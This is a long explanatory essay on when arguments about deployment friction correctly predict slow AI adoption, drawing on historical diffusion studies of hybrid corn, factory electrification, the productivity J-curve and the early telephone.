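# When deployment-friction arguments correctly predict slow AI adoption

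## What is a deployment-friction argument, and how can it be tested?

A deployment-friction argument (a friction argument, for short) is a forecast that people will be slow to use a technology that works, because of obstacles to adopting it. Firms have to pay for the technology, staff have to learn it, and laws written for older methods may stand in the way. Such delays are common, and researchers have studied them since the 1940s, in cases from seed corn to hospital scanners. Forecasters now disagree about how far the same reasoning applies to artificial intelligence (AI).

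Legal work is one example. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI may become very good at legal tasks but expect it to spread slowly through the profession. Lawyers need time to learn the tools and rearrange their work around them. American states also forbid people without a law license from applying legal knowledge to someone's particular circumstances, and it is unclear how these laws apply to AI tools. A nonprofit that built a chatbot to help debtors answer a collection lawsuit would risk fines and even criminal charges. If such rules keep people from using the tools, Curl and colleagues write, AI will not help them reach their legal goals "regardless of how advanced it becomes."

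Deployment friction is any cost or obstacle to using a technology at work other than the technology's inability to do the task. A friction argument therefore differs from the more familiar complaint that the technology is not good enough, which is about capability. Capability is what a system can do reliably when it has the access and information the task needs. If a law firm doesn't use a chatbot for its briefs because the chatbot invents precedents, the firm has a capability problem that a better model would solve. If the firm has an excellent model but a client forbids the firm to upload the files, the obstacle is friction, and improving the model would not remove it.

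In the legal essay, Curl and colleagues also expect AI to set off an arms race in which both sides of a lawsuit file more and longer documents, so that winning costs as much as before. This is not a friction argument in the sense used here, because the arms race could only happen if lawyers adopted AI in large numbers. It is a reason to expect disappointing benefits and is compatible with fast adoption.

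*Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on labor, lists several forms of friction: costs, complementary investments, data availability, governance constraints, managers' beliefs, workers' acceptance, and the fit between AI output and the quality that later steps of the work require. Only the last is ambiguous, because a poor fit can be due to friction, as when sound output arrives in the wrong format, or to a lack of capability, as when the output is full of mistakes.

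Forecasts can differ by decades depending on whether people have capability or deployment in mind. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast had machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but labor becoming fully automated only in 2116. The later date requires economic deployment as well as capability, so part of the 69-year gap reflects an unstated friction argument. Friction doesn't explain the whole gap, because the wording of the question alone can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

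### Four stages between a model and a changed workplace

A claim of "slow adoption" can be tested only if it specifies what is slow. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the path to AI's effects into two stages of development and two of diffusion, which is the spread of adoption through a population over time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those effects to arrive gradually even if capabilities advance quickly. The table applies their scheme to a law firm. Its early examples follow a review of Narayanan and Kapoor's work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, and its measures and brakes come from the slides for Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*.

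| Stage | Example | Usual measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A developer trains a better language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Product | A vendor builds a legal research tool on the model | Studies of how much the tool helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Adoption | Lawyers start to use the tool | Surveys | Learning curves |
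| Adaptation | The firm changes its staffing, billing and review of work | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

Friction arguments mostly concern adoption and adaptation. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and it can come long before the other parts of deployment. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which studies firms' use of ChatGPT, describes adoption as "only the beginning of deployment." The later parts include intensity of use (how often, for how long and for how many tasks people use the technology) and complementary change (the new skills, software, rules and work processes that a technology needs before it pays off).

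A forecaster can therefore expect fast adoption and slow adaptation without contradiction. But a friction argument is testable only if its author says beforehand which stage will be slow. Otherwise, someone who predicted that lawyers would ignore AI, and then sees a survey in which most of them use it, can claim to have meant adaptation.

### What makes people adopt

The sociologist Everett Rogers gave the best-known account of adoption in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983). He describes any new technology or practice by five attributes, each of which can cause friction at work.

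Relative advantage is the degree to which people see the new thing as better than what it replaces. A contract-drafting tool that saves six hours clearly helps a lawyer on a fixed fee but may not help one who bills by the hour. Compatibility is how well the new thing fits people's values, past experience and needs. Doctors who already dictate their notes, for example, will find an AI transcriber familiar. Complexity is how hard the new thing is to understand and use, and it is the only one of the five attributes that slows adoption as it increases. An AI agent that works only after someone has written instructions and set permissions is harder for an office manager to use than a spelling checker.

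Trialability is how easily people can try an innovation on a small scale. One accountant can try a chatbot on one spreadsheet, but a company can hardly try a new payroll system on three employees. Observability is how visible the results are to other people. Colleagues notice when someone finishes a report in an hour, but nobody sees the security breach that a monitoring tool prevented. Rogers found that preventive innovations spread especially slowly.

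In the studies that Rogers reviewed, the five attributes explained between 49 and 87 percent of the variation in the speed of adoption. These figures are weaker evidence of predictive power than they appear, because most of the studies asked people about an innovation's attributes after it had spread. Rogers called this "postdiction instead of prediction." A farmer who has used a new seed for ten years will probably remember it as simple and advantageous. Rogers also held that adopters' own perceptions determine how fast an innovation spreads, so an outside expert's list of obstacles may leave out the most important one.

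### Three ways to be slow

Diffusion usually follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted one such curve, the logistic, to the spread of hybrid seed corn through American farming districts, and could describe the differences between districts with three numbers. The curve is

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where P(t) is the share of the population using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling, b is the speed, and a fixes how far along the process is at time zero. A friction argument can be a forecast of a later start (a lower a), a slower spread (a lower b) or a lower ceiling (a lower K). A hospital that has to wait for a regulator starts late. A bank that trains one department at a time spreads the tool slowly. If the law reserves judging for humans, AI use in courts has a ceiling whatever the date.

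The speed, b, determines how many years adoption takes. Adoption reaches 10% of the ceiling when e^−(a + bt) equals 9, which means a + bt is about −2.2, and 90% when a + bt is about +2.2. Since a + bt grows by b each year, this increase of 4.4 takes 4.4/b years, or about 4.4 years if b = 1 and 8.8 if b = 0.5. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, used a slightly narrower range, in which a speed of 1 means four years from 12% to 88%.

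Which of the three numbers a forecaster has in mind matters a good deal. The baseline row describes an imaginary AI tool that 10% of firms use in year 0 and that would, without friction, spread to all firms at b = 1. Each of the other rows changes one number.

| Case | Year 0 | Year 4 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friction (a = −2.2, b = 1, K = 100%) | 10% | 86% | over 99% |
| Two-year later start (a = −4.2) | 1% | 45% | 98% |
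| Half the speed (b = 0.5) | 10% | 45% | 86% |
| Lower ceiling (K = 52%) | 5% | 45% | 52% |

A survey in year 4 would find 45% of firms using the tool in every case with friction, about half of what a forecaster who ignored friction expected. By year 8, a late start makes almost no difference, while a low ceiling leaves nearly half of all firms without the tool. A single disappointing adoption figure is therefore weak evidence for any particular friction argument, and someone who predicted a permanent ceiling can look right for years when adoption is only delayed.

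The strength of people's resistance also doesn't determine whether it will delay a technology or cap its adoption. *Why, when, and how fast innovations are adopted* (Gonçalves, Laguna and Iglesias, 2012) simulates a population in which each person adopts when A − u + Jn is greater than zero. Here A is the appeal of the new product, u is that person's resistance (a random number between 0 and 1), n is the share of people who have already adopted, and J is the strength of their influence on others. Resistance is the same in each case, but the outcome depends on J. When J is 1, everyone eventually adopts, and A affects only how long that takes. When J is below 1, adoption stops at A/(1 − J), which is 20% if A is 0.1 and J is 0.5. These ceilings look firmer than real ones because the model assumes that a person's resistance never changes and the product never improves. Griliches, for example,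 expected the ceilings for corn to move when breeders produced better hybrids.

### What a friction argument has to establish

A friction argument is correct only if the obstacle is real, it lasts, and nobody has a way around it.

An obstacle is real if it changes what people do. The rules on practicing law without a license pass this test. In 2011, customers in Missouri sued LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents. The company paid compensation and changed its business model. The North Carolina State Bar won conditions on its service in 2015, and further suits followed in California and New Jersey. An obstacle that managers mention in surveys but that changes nobody's decision would fail the test.

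Judging how long obstacles will last is much harder. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users ran one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically, and use rose dramatically. Air traffic control, by contrast, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. When states loosen legal restrictions, the change may or may not last. Arizona and Utah both loosened their restrictions on who may own and finance a law firm. Arizona kept its looser rules, and the number of firms authorized under them grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah tightened its requirements again, and its number fell from 39 to 11.

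The third condition is easy to forget because forecasters tend to focus on the people an obstacle stops and overlook those who get around it. Curl and colleagues recall that Uber and Airbnb accepted fines, grew quickly, and became so common that lawmakers had little choice but to legalize what they did. A debtor who asks a general-purpose chatbot a legal question at home also avoids the obstacle that stops the nonprofit.

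A forecaster can predict the speed of adoption correctly for the wrong reason. Some districts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. Griliches pointed out that good hybrids for southern conditions began to appear only in the mid-1940s, because breeders had to develop seed separately for each locality. For most of the delay, southern farmers had no hybrids worth adopting. An observer in 1936 who thought these farmers were too set in their ways to change would have predicted the delay correctly but blamed them for a lack of suitable seed. El Malouf and Bahemia (2023), in a review also called *Diffusion of Innovations*, list this habit of blaming individuals for a system's failings among the standing criticisms of diffusion research.

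A forecast that is right for the wrong reason leads to errors later, when conditions change. Someone who had blamed slow adoption on the farmers rather than the seed had no reason to revise the forecast when the new seed arrived. Yet reasons are difficult to establish even in hindsight. Griliches thought profit explained most of the differences between regions, but conceded that poor corn land and poor people went together so often that he could hardly separate their effects in the data. Rogers thought it "ridiculous" to treat economic factors as the sole predictors, and pointed to hybrid sorghum in Kansas, where compatibility had mattered more than profitability. Rogers reports that a later reanalysis of the corn data found both sides partly right.

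The evidence is even thinner for AI. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters of advanced AI have almost no resolved forecasts to check their methods against. Older office technologies have known outcomes, and people made friction arguments about them too. The four questions below for comparing those cases are original to this reference.

1. *Does the obstacle lie in the technology or in the institution?* A manufacturer can fix an awkward product in its next version. Reforming an institution may require many people to agree, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the timing of such reforms far less predictable than changes in users' habits.

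2. *Can one person adopt alone?* Rogers found that the more people a decision involves, the slower adoption tends to be: American cities fluoridated their water sooner when a mayor or city manager decided than when voters did. Communication technologies add a further difficulty, because they are of little use until they reach critical mass, the number of users beyond which they keep spreading unaided.

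3. *Is the old method still good enough?* Gonçalves and colleagues give the example of early digital cameras, whose pictures were often no better than those on film. People with a satisfactory method and years of practice in it can afford to wait.

4. *Can newcomers bypass incumbents?* An incumbent is an established firm with existing staff, systems and customers, all of which make change expensive. A new firm with no hourly billing to protect can organize its work around AI from its first day, provided it can get permission to operate.

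## How long did earlier technologies take to spread, and what held them back?

Hybrid corn is one of the best-documented cases of a technology spreading among independent businesses, and people can accurately describe its spread as slow or fast depending on the date they count from. Griliches dates the proposal to cross inbred lines of corn to 1908, and the method that made the seed affordable to 1918. Iowa farmers planted hybrids on about 10% of their corn land in 1936 and 90% in 1940. Reaching the first 10% therefore took 28 years from the proposal and 18 from the affordable method, but going from 10% to 90% took only four.

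Hybrid corn is made by crossing inbred lines. Inbreeding corn for several generations weakens the plants, but crossing the right lines restores their vigor and can yield more than ordinary corn. Farmers had always saved seed from their own best ears, but hybrid seed loses much of its advantage after one generation, so anyone who switched had to buy new seed every spring.

### How farmers made up their minds

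The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross asked Iowa farmers when they had first heard of hybrid corn, when they had planted it, and who had persuaded them. Their 1943 article, *The Diffusion of Hybrid Seed Corn in Two Iowa Communities*, became the model for thousands of later studies. According to the encyclopedia article *Agricultural Innovation*, 10% of the 259 farmers had adopted the seed by 1933, another 30% adopted it by 1936, and all but two had adopted it by 1941. Farmers typically heard about the seed from salesmen, but their neighbors persuaded them to try it.

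By these figures, 40% of the farmers had adopted by 1936, when hybrids covered only about a tenth of Iowa's corn land. Part of the difference may be that the two communities weren't representative of the state, but much of it is because farmers adopted gradually. Griliches notes that almost nobody planted hybrids on all of their corn land the first time. They tried the seed on a small part and expanded later. A count of adopters would have made hybrid corn look well established when most of the land was still planted with the old seed.

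According to *Agricultural Innovation*, the average farmer took nine years to go from hearing about hybrid corn to adopting it. A pamphlet from Iowa's agricultural extension service, *How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, gives seven. Both figures rely on farmers' memories. They also include years when there was little hybrid seed to buy, since Pioneer, the first company devoted to it, sold no variety that lasted more than a few years until 1931. A farmer who heard about hybrids in 1928 and planted them in 1936 may therefore have hesitated for much less than eight years.

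Even so, some farmers did hesitate. *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, a later bulletin by Ryan and Gross, reports that some Iowa farmers used the seed ten years or more before others did. A chemical weed spray that reached Iowa in 1944 spread much faster: the first group to adopt it took an average of 1.7 years and the last group 3.1 years. *Agricultural Innovation* suggests that farmers who have already adopted several innovations take up the next one more quickly.

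Good evidence for a technology doesn't always make it spread quickly. Rogers gives the example of scurvy, a vitamin deficiency that once killed more sailors than war did. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the crew of one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other ships had died by the middle of the voyage. The navy physician James Lind confirmed in 1747 that citrus fruit worked, but the British Navy didn't adopt it until 1795, and merchant shipping authorities didn't until 1865. Lind had little standing in naval medicine, other remedies had their own advocates, and the reports from Captain Cook's voyages did not support citrus. Individual sailors also couldn't make the decision for the fleet, whereas an Iowa farmer who liked the look of a neighbor's field could order seed for the next spring.

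### Where the seed paid

Ryan and Gross could explain why one farmer adopted before another, but not why Iowa was so far ahead of Georgia. To study that gap, Griliches fitted logistic curves to data from 31 states and 132 smaller districts. The table gives his estimates for six states. The number of years from 10% to 90% is 4.4/b, where b is the speed.

| State | Year hybrids reached 10% of their ceiling | Speed (b) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn land) |
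|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Ohio | 1937 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 100% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 94% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

Georgia reached 90% of its ceiling almost 17 years after Iowa, and the late start accounts for about 12 of those years. Tennessee's farmers began five years before Georgia's but adopted so slowly that both states neared their ceilings at about the same time.

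Griliches traced the late starts mainly to the seed producers. Since each region needed its own hybrids, companies went first where they expected to sell the most seed. In the Corn Belt, salesmen who called on each farm sold almost 90% of the seed. In the South, where corn fields were small and scattered, these visits would have cost too much, so farmers had to go to a store. Once hybrids clearly outyielded the old varieties in an area's field trials, they took only about two more years on average to reach the 10% mark.

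The statistical support for this account is uneven. When Griliches grouped districts by the year they reached 10%, the density of corn growing had a correlation of −0.82 with that year, so denser areas tended to start sooner. Across individual states the correlation was only −0.44. Dense corn areas also lie next to each other, so it is hard to tell whether seed companies followed profit or expanded into the next county. Griliches conceded that the numbers "may not be too conclusive" and relied partly on what seed executives said about their decisions. State authorities in parts of the country also caused some of the delay by using their police powers to keep out seed companies from elsewhere and protect local ones.

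Profit explains the differences in speed rather better. Hybrids raised yields by roughly the same percentage everywhere, so they added more bushels where yields were already high. A 20% gain adds ten bushels on an acre that yields 50, but only three on an acre that yields 15. Yields before hybrids and average corn acreage per farm together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in speed among states. Griliches suggested that higher profits sped up adoption because people respond faster to a larger reward and need less time to notice a larger difference. An index of farm families' standard of living did not significantly improve the prediction.

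The ceilings also had economic causes. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrid seed was not profitable except on irrigated or better land, and its share levelled off at 30% to 60%. Southern families that grew corn to feed themselves, a cow and a few chickens had no use for a bigger harvest. These farmers had a sound reason to keep the old seed, and persuasion would not have changed it.

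The curves may be smoother than actual adoption was. The acreage figures came from mail surveys that about 70% of recipients ignored, and the federal board told state statisticians to use a growth curve when they were in doubt. Griliches read the board's correspondence and concluded that this instruction had mattered little, because the published figures were still full of irregularities.

### Did it pay from the beginning?

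In *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, an economic history of hybrid corn's first years, Sutch (2008) disputes Griliches's assumption that hybrids were clearly better from the start. In Iowa's official field trials between 1926 and 1933, hybrids yielded 9.3% more than ordinary corn on average, well short of the 15% to 20% that Griliches used. A typical Iowa farmer, who harvested 38 bushels an acre, could expect fewer than four extra bushels an acre, and the best farmers about six.

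A bushel of seed cost $6 and planted two acres, so the seed cost $3 an acre. Corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932, so a farmer needed about nine extra bushels an acre to cover the cost. On these figures, switching lost money. That conclusion depends on the price of corn, since five extra bushels would have been enough at 60 cents a bushel, but it fits how few farmers switched in the early 1930s.

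Sutch credits marketing for persuading farmers to buy hybrid corn seed. Pioneer gave reluctant farmers enough free seed for half their land and took half of the additional harvest as payment, so the company carried the risk. Pioneer's founder, Henry Wallace, became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933, and the department promoted hybrids heavily. In the 1936 drought, hybrids yielded about twice as much as other corn in many parts of Iowa, and their share of the state's corn land rose by 21 percentage points the next year. Sutch admits that the drought's effect is hard to separate from that of the department's 1936 yearbook, which advertised the new breeding.

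Many farmers also had personal reasons to resist hybrids. They took pride in selecting their own seed, a skill that hybrids made useless, and they disliked depending on a salesman every year. An observer in 1932 could have heard these objections from plenty of farmers. But once the advantage of hybrids became obvious, these feelings delayed most Iowans by only a few years, which suggests that they had mattered mostly because the gain was small or doubtful.

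Sutch's criticism weakens Griliches's dates more than his general view. Griliches had predicted that wherever farmers seemed slow to adopt something profitable, a closer look would show that it was less profitable than it appeared. Iowa in the early 1930s is such a case, which makes the few farmers who bought early hard to explain.

### Imitation among companies

Corn farmers bought seed by the bag and could stop after a season, but a railroad that switches to diesel locomotives makes a much larger commitment. In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, Edwin Mansfield (1961) studied how twelve innovations of this sort spread among large firms in coal mining, steel, brewing and the railroads. It took an average of 7.8 years for half of the firms to adopt an innovation, with a range from under one year to 15 years.

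Sutch describes Mansfield's model as borrowed from the study of epidemics. The more firms have adopted an innovation, the more likely each remaining firm is to adopt it, which produces the logistic curve. Mansfield found that two quantities explained most of the difference in adoption speed between innovations. One was profitability, measured as the payback period firms normally required divided by the innovation's actual payback period. The other was the size of the investment as a percentage of a firm's assets. Each one-unit increase in profitability raised the speed by about 0.53, and each additional percentage point of assets lowered it by about 0.027.

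Suppose a machine pays for itself twice as fast as firms demand and spreads at a speed of 0.5, which means it takes 8.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of firms. If it paid for itself three times as fast as firms demand, its speed would be about 1.03 and the spread would take 4.3 years. If it also required an additional investment equal to a tenth of the firm's assets, the speed would fall to 0.76 and the spread would take 5.8 years. In this example, the additional investment slows adoption, but the faster payback more than makes up for it.

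These coefficients come from only twelve innovations, all successful, and the sample left out small firms. They are better for judging whether a factor speeds or slows adoption than for calculating how fast a new technology will spread. Griliches nevertheless welcomed the study as confirmation that the pattern in corn was not limited to farming.

### The 45-year average

The most quoted figure on slow diffusion comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010), which used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag varied a great deal between technologies and countries, and it was shorter for newer technologies.

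The 45 years run from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, and exclude the time it then took to spread among the country's firms or households. In terms of the S-curve, Comin and Hobijn measured how late the curve started. Records of a country's first users are rare, so they inferred the starting date from the shape of the later growth in use, since a country that began recently is still on the steep early part of its curve.

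Comin and Mestieri (2018) studied 25 technologies in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies, but they have fallen further behind in how intensively they use them. A country may get its first tractors almost as early as its neighbor and still have far fewer tractors per farm decades later. Comin and Mestieri attribute much of the divergence in incomes during the twentieth century to this gap in use.

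The 45-year average is a poor starting point for a forecast about offices in one rich country. It covers countries that lacked the roads, power or money to use a technology, as well as the countries that invented it. It also counts from invention, which can come long before there is a product worth buying. Counting from invention makes Iowa look slow to adopt hybrid corn, although its farmers made most of the switch in four years. And a technology's arrival in a country is weak evidence of how many of its accountants or nurses use it.

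American households are a somewhat closer comparison. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fits a trend to data on household technologies such as electricity and microwave ovens. On that trend, the time to reach 70% of households fell from around 40 years for technologies introduced in 1900 to around 17 for those introduced in 2000. The calculation excludes every product that had not reached 70% by 2005, so it shows only how fast successful products spread. Households also differ from workplaces, because a family can plug in a microwave oven without reorganizing the kitchen, while a factory that bought electric motors had much more to change.

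### Rebuilding the factory around the motor

Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) made the electrification of American factories the standard example of slow adaptation. Electric motors were on sale in the 1880s, but in 1899 they drove less than 5% of factory machinery. Their share was about a quarter in 1909 and a little over half around 1920. Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) gives a share of 78% in 1929, some 45 years after a factory first installed an electric motor.

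A nineteenth-century factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned a long iron shaft, which turned other shafts along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts ran from these down to the machines. The whole system had to turn even if only one lathe was in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire floor. Because the shafts and belts lost power over distance, owners packed their machines close to the shafts and put up heavy, multi-storey buildings that could carry the load.

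The simplest way to electrify a factory was to replace the steam engine with a large electric motor. The shafts, belts and building stayed the same, and most of the inefficiency remained. Power was a small part of most manufacturers' costs, so the savings seldom justified the expense of switching.

Many factories then moved to group drive, in which several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. A manager could shut down one group while the others ran. This saved more power and made breakdowns less disruptive, but each machine still had to stand under a shaft so that a belt could drive it.

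The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Wires could go anywhere, so engineers could arrange machines in the order the work followed. Single-story buildings became practical, and they were cheaper because their roofs no longer had to hold up the shafts. Removing the belts made room for overhead cranes and improved the light. A firm could repair or extend one part of the factory while the rest kept working. But the owner of a four-story mill could not get most of these benefits without building a new factory.

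David's main explanation for the delay is that the old factories still worked. Suppose a steam-driven plant costs $10,000 a year to run and an electric one $7,000, while the yearly cost of capital is $4,000 for new steam equipment and $5,000 for new electric equipment. Someone building a factory compares $14,000 for steam with $12,000 for electricity and chooses electricity. Someone who already owns a steam plant cannot recover the money spent on it, so they compare $10,000 with $12,000 and keep the steam plant. Both owners are acting sensibly and know all about electric motors. The second will switch when the steam engine wears out or the price of electricity falls far enough.

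David found roughly this pattern. Young and fast-growing industries, which were building new plants anyway, electrified early, while established ones waited. Meanwhile, electric utilities built larger power stations and charged less. Architects and engineers also had to learn to design the new kind of factory, which they could do only by building some. Manufacturing productivity rose sharply in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the growth of electric motor capacity.

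Factory electrification supports friction arguments about adaptation, but with some limits. Friction doesn't explain all of the 45 years, because the technology was still improving while factories waited. Practical alternating-current motors, which suited factories far better than the earliest designs, appeared only around 1890. David also warned against treating computers as if they were dynamos. Electrification was slow largely because factories had durable buildings that took a long time to wear out, and a business that runs mainly on laptops and software has far fewer long-lived assets. Its routines, contracts and staff may be just as hard to replace, but they don't age on the same schedule as a steam engine.

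### Costs before gains

Redesigning a factory takes planning and training, and company accounts record little of this as investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) works out the consequences for general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing, which are useful in most industries but require complementary changes in each.

A hypothetical company has 100 employees and sells 100 units of output a year. It buys new software and assigns ten employees to rewrite its procedures around the software. The other 90 produce 90 units, so output per employee appears to fall by 10%. The ten have produced a better way of working, which is valuable, but the company doesn't sell it and statisticians don't count it. Later all 100 employees use the new procedures and produce 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, from 90 to 115, with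 no visible cause. The statistics understate progress while the company is investing and overstate it once the investment pays off. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the unrecorded investment associated with American computer hardware and software. Including it would have put productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. The estimate relies on stock prices, because a company whose market value exceeds its recorded assets presumably owns something unrecorded. If investors are too optimistic, the estimate will include valuable procedures that don't exist.

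Someone who expects large benefits from a technology can also use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result as the bottom of the J, and nobody can refute this without data on what happens to the same businesses later. Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) provided such data in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, using detailed US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. The surveys asked about AI with industrial uses and predate ChatGPT.

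Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run. They also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, as one would expect if they were reorganizing production. Those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others. Older businesses suffered the largest losses, and about a third of the losses among older factories came from giving up structured management practices, such as tracking production targets.

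This is better evidence for the J-curve than national statistics because it shows the dip and the recovery in individual factories. The evidence for the recovery is weaker, since it covers only early adopters that survived, and some of the others may have failed because their investment never paid off. The results also suggest why an incumbent might reasonably hold back, because older businesses lost more when they adopted the same technology. A manager who has to show results within a year may reject a project that would pay off over five, and competitors who see the first adopters struggle may decide to wait.

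### Who has to learn, and who gains

In all of these cases the person who decided to adopt also expected the profit. Inside a company, the person who decides and the person who profits are often different people. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin et al., 2017) describes an experiment that shows how much this can matter. It took place in Sialkot, Pakistan, which makes a large share of the world's hand-stitched soccer balls. The standard ball has 20 six-sided panels and 12 five-sided ones. Workers called cutters stamp them out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Five-sided shapes don't fit together neatly, so much of the sheet goes to waste.

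The researchers designed a die that cut more five-sided panels from each sheet by packing them more tightly. It lowered the cost of a ball by only about 1%, but profit margins were thin, the die was cheap, and nearly every firm stood to gain. They gave it to 35 randomly chosen firms and showed them how to use it. Fifteen months later, only five had adopted it.

Atkin and colleagues suspected that the way firms paid their cutters held back adoption of the new die. Most cutters earned a fixed amount per panel, however much leather they wasted. The die slowed them down while they learned to use it, so they would have lost income while the owner saved leather. Owners seldom did the cutting themselves and relied on their workers' opinion of the die, so a cutter who disliked it had good reason to say it didn't work well.

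To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment with the 31 of these firms that were still active. In 15 of them, chosen at random, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's wages if the workers showed the owner that they could use the new method. Thirteen of those 15 firms had not yet adopted the die, and five of the 13 then did. None of the 13 comparable firms without the bonus adopted it. If the bonus had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about one time in 25.

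The obstacle had blocked a profitable technology for more than a year, but anyone who identified it could have removed it cheaply, because the bonus was tiny compared with what a large producer could save. Most owners didn't pay such a bonus themselves, either because they believed what their cutters told them or because changing how they paid people seemed like more trouble than a 1% saving was worth. The sample is small, and pay cannot have been the only obstacle, since eight of the 13 firms whose workers could earn the bonus still did not adopt the die.

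## Which objections to the telephone proved right?

Many of the early objections to the telephone were accurate, though people now remember its critics mainly for being wrong. The telephone also led to two innovations, switching equipment that connected calls without an operator and the video call, which spread far more slowly than their supporters or opponents expected.

### Errand boys

In May 1879 a House of Commons committee asked William Preece, electrician to the British Post Office, whether the public would adopt the telephone widely. "I think not," he replied. He suspected that reports of its use in America were exaggerated, and added that Americans needed it more because Britain had "a superabundance of messengers, errand boys, and things of that kind" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hello?*, 2009).

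Preece argued that the old method was good enough, and prices at the time support him. According to *Troublesome telephony*, a history of Britain's first telephone exchanges, a subscription cost between £15 and £20 a year in most towns until 1891. The Post Office paid its youngest London telegraph boys seven shillings a week, or £18 4s. a year. A boy was therefore cheaper than a telephone in London, where the subscription was £20, though not in the cheapest towns. He could also carry parcels and deliver messages to people who weren't telephone subscribers.

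Britain's largest telephone company had only 23,585 subscribers' lines in 1889, in a country of more than 30 million people, so Preece's forecast held up for at least a decade. His employer, the Post Office, caused some of the delay. It had a monopoly on telegraphy, and in 1880 it won a court ruling that a telephone was legally a telegraph. It then licensed telephone companies to operate only within a few miles of a town's center, took 10% of their receipts, and forbade them to open public call offices for non-subscribers. It dropped the restrictions on distance and call offices in 1884, and lines between towns then multiplied.

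Subscribers also complained about noise and a lack of privacy. Most lines were single wires that used the earth to complete the circuit, and they picked up signals from neighboring wires. Preece compared the noise to hail on a window. Businessmen worried more that they could overhear each other's calls. These were failures of capability, and better equipment fixed them. Carbon transmitters sent a stronger signal, and a second wire in place of the earth cut most of the interference. But the second wire made the service more expensive, so companies were slow to install it. In Newcastle, subscribers often paid for two telephones, one on the Post Office's clearer lines and one on a company's network that reached other towns.

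Early telephone calls could take a long time to connect. One Leeds solicitor gave up his telephone in the 1880s because he could have visited most of the people he called in less time. On early switchboards one operator took the request and shouted it across the room to another. Newer boards gave every operator access to every line, and Liverpool installed one in 1884. When the city's Chamber of Commerce complained about the service a year later, it listed wrong numbers, calls cut off and rude operators, but not slow connections.

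Other objections remained true even as the equipment improved. A telephone call left no written record, which mattered to customers such as the Army. The Post Office's first standard telephone made this worse because the user had to hold a listening tube to each ear, leaving no hand free for notes. Later designs freed one hand, but anyone who needed a document still had to write one. *The Times* warned in 1879 that telephone callers would interrupt businessmen over trivial matters. An Edinburgh subscriber threatened to cancel in 1884 because new public call boxes would let "any person off the street" demand his attention. The London company suggested that busy subscribers have a clerk answer first.

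*The Times* was right about the interruptions, but people put up with them because they wanted to be able to call others. An accurate objection can therefore be a poor forecast of adoption if the technology's benefits come to outweigh the nuisance. Noise and slow connections delayed the telephone's adoption for as long as they lasted, and high prices delayed it for longer.

People who didn't want a telephone could also slow its adoption. Companies needed landowners' permission to hang wires over their property, and many landowners refused because the wires were ugly or might fall. A parliamentary committee concluded in 1885 that the public greatly exaggerated the danger, but landowners could still refuse. Burying the wires would have meant digging up streets, which private companies had no right to do.

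The first British subscribers were mostly businesses and professionals, including shipping firms, hotels, stockbrokers and doctors. Households took much longer to get telephones, even in America. As late as 1934, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Consumer Communications Reform (H.R.8, S.30)*, only 31% of American households had one, 57 years after the Bell Telephone Company was founded. That was during the Depression, when some families were giving up their telephones. The decline was especially long on farms, and a million fewer American farms had telephones in 1940 than in 1920. An S-curve can level off before everyone has adopted a technology, but it doesn't allow for a fall like this.

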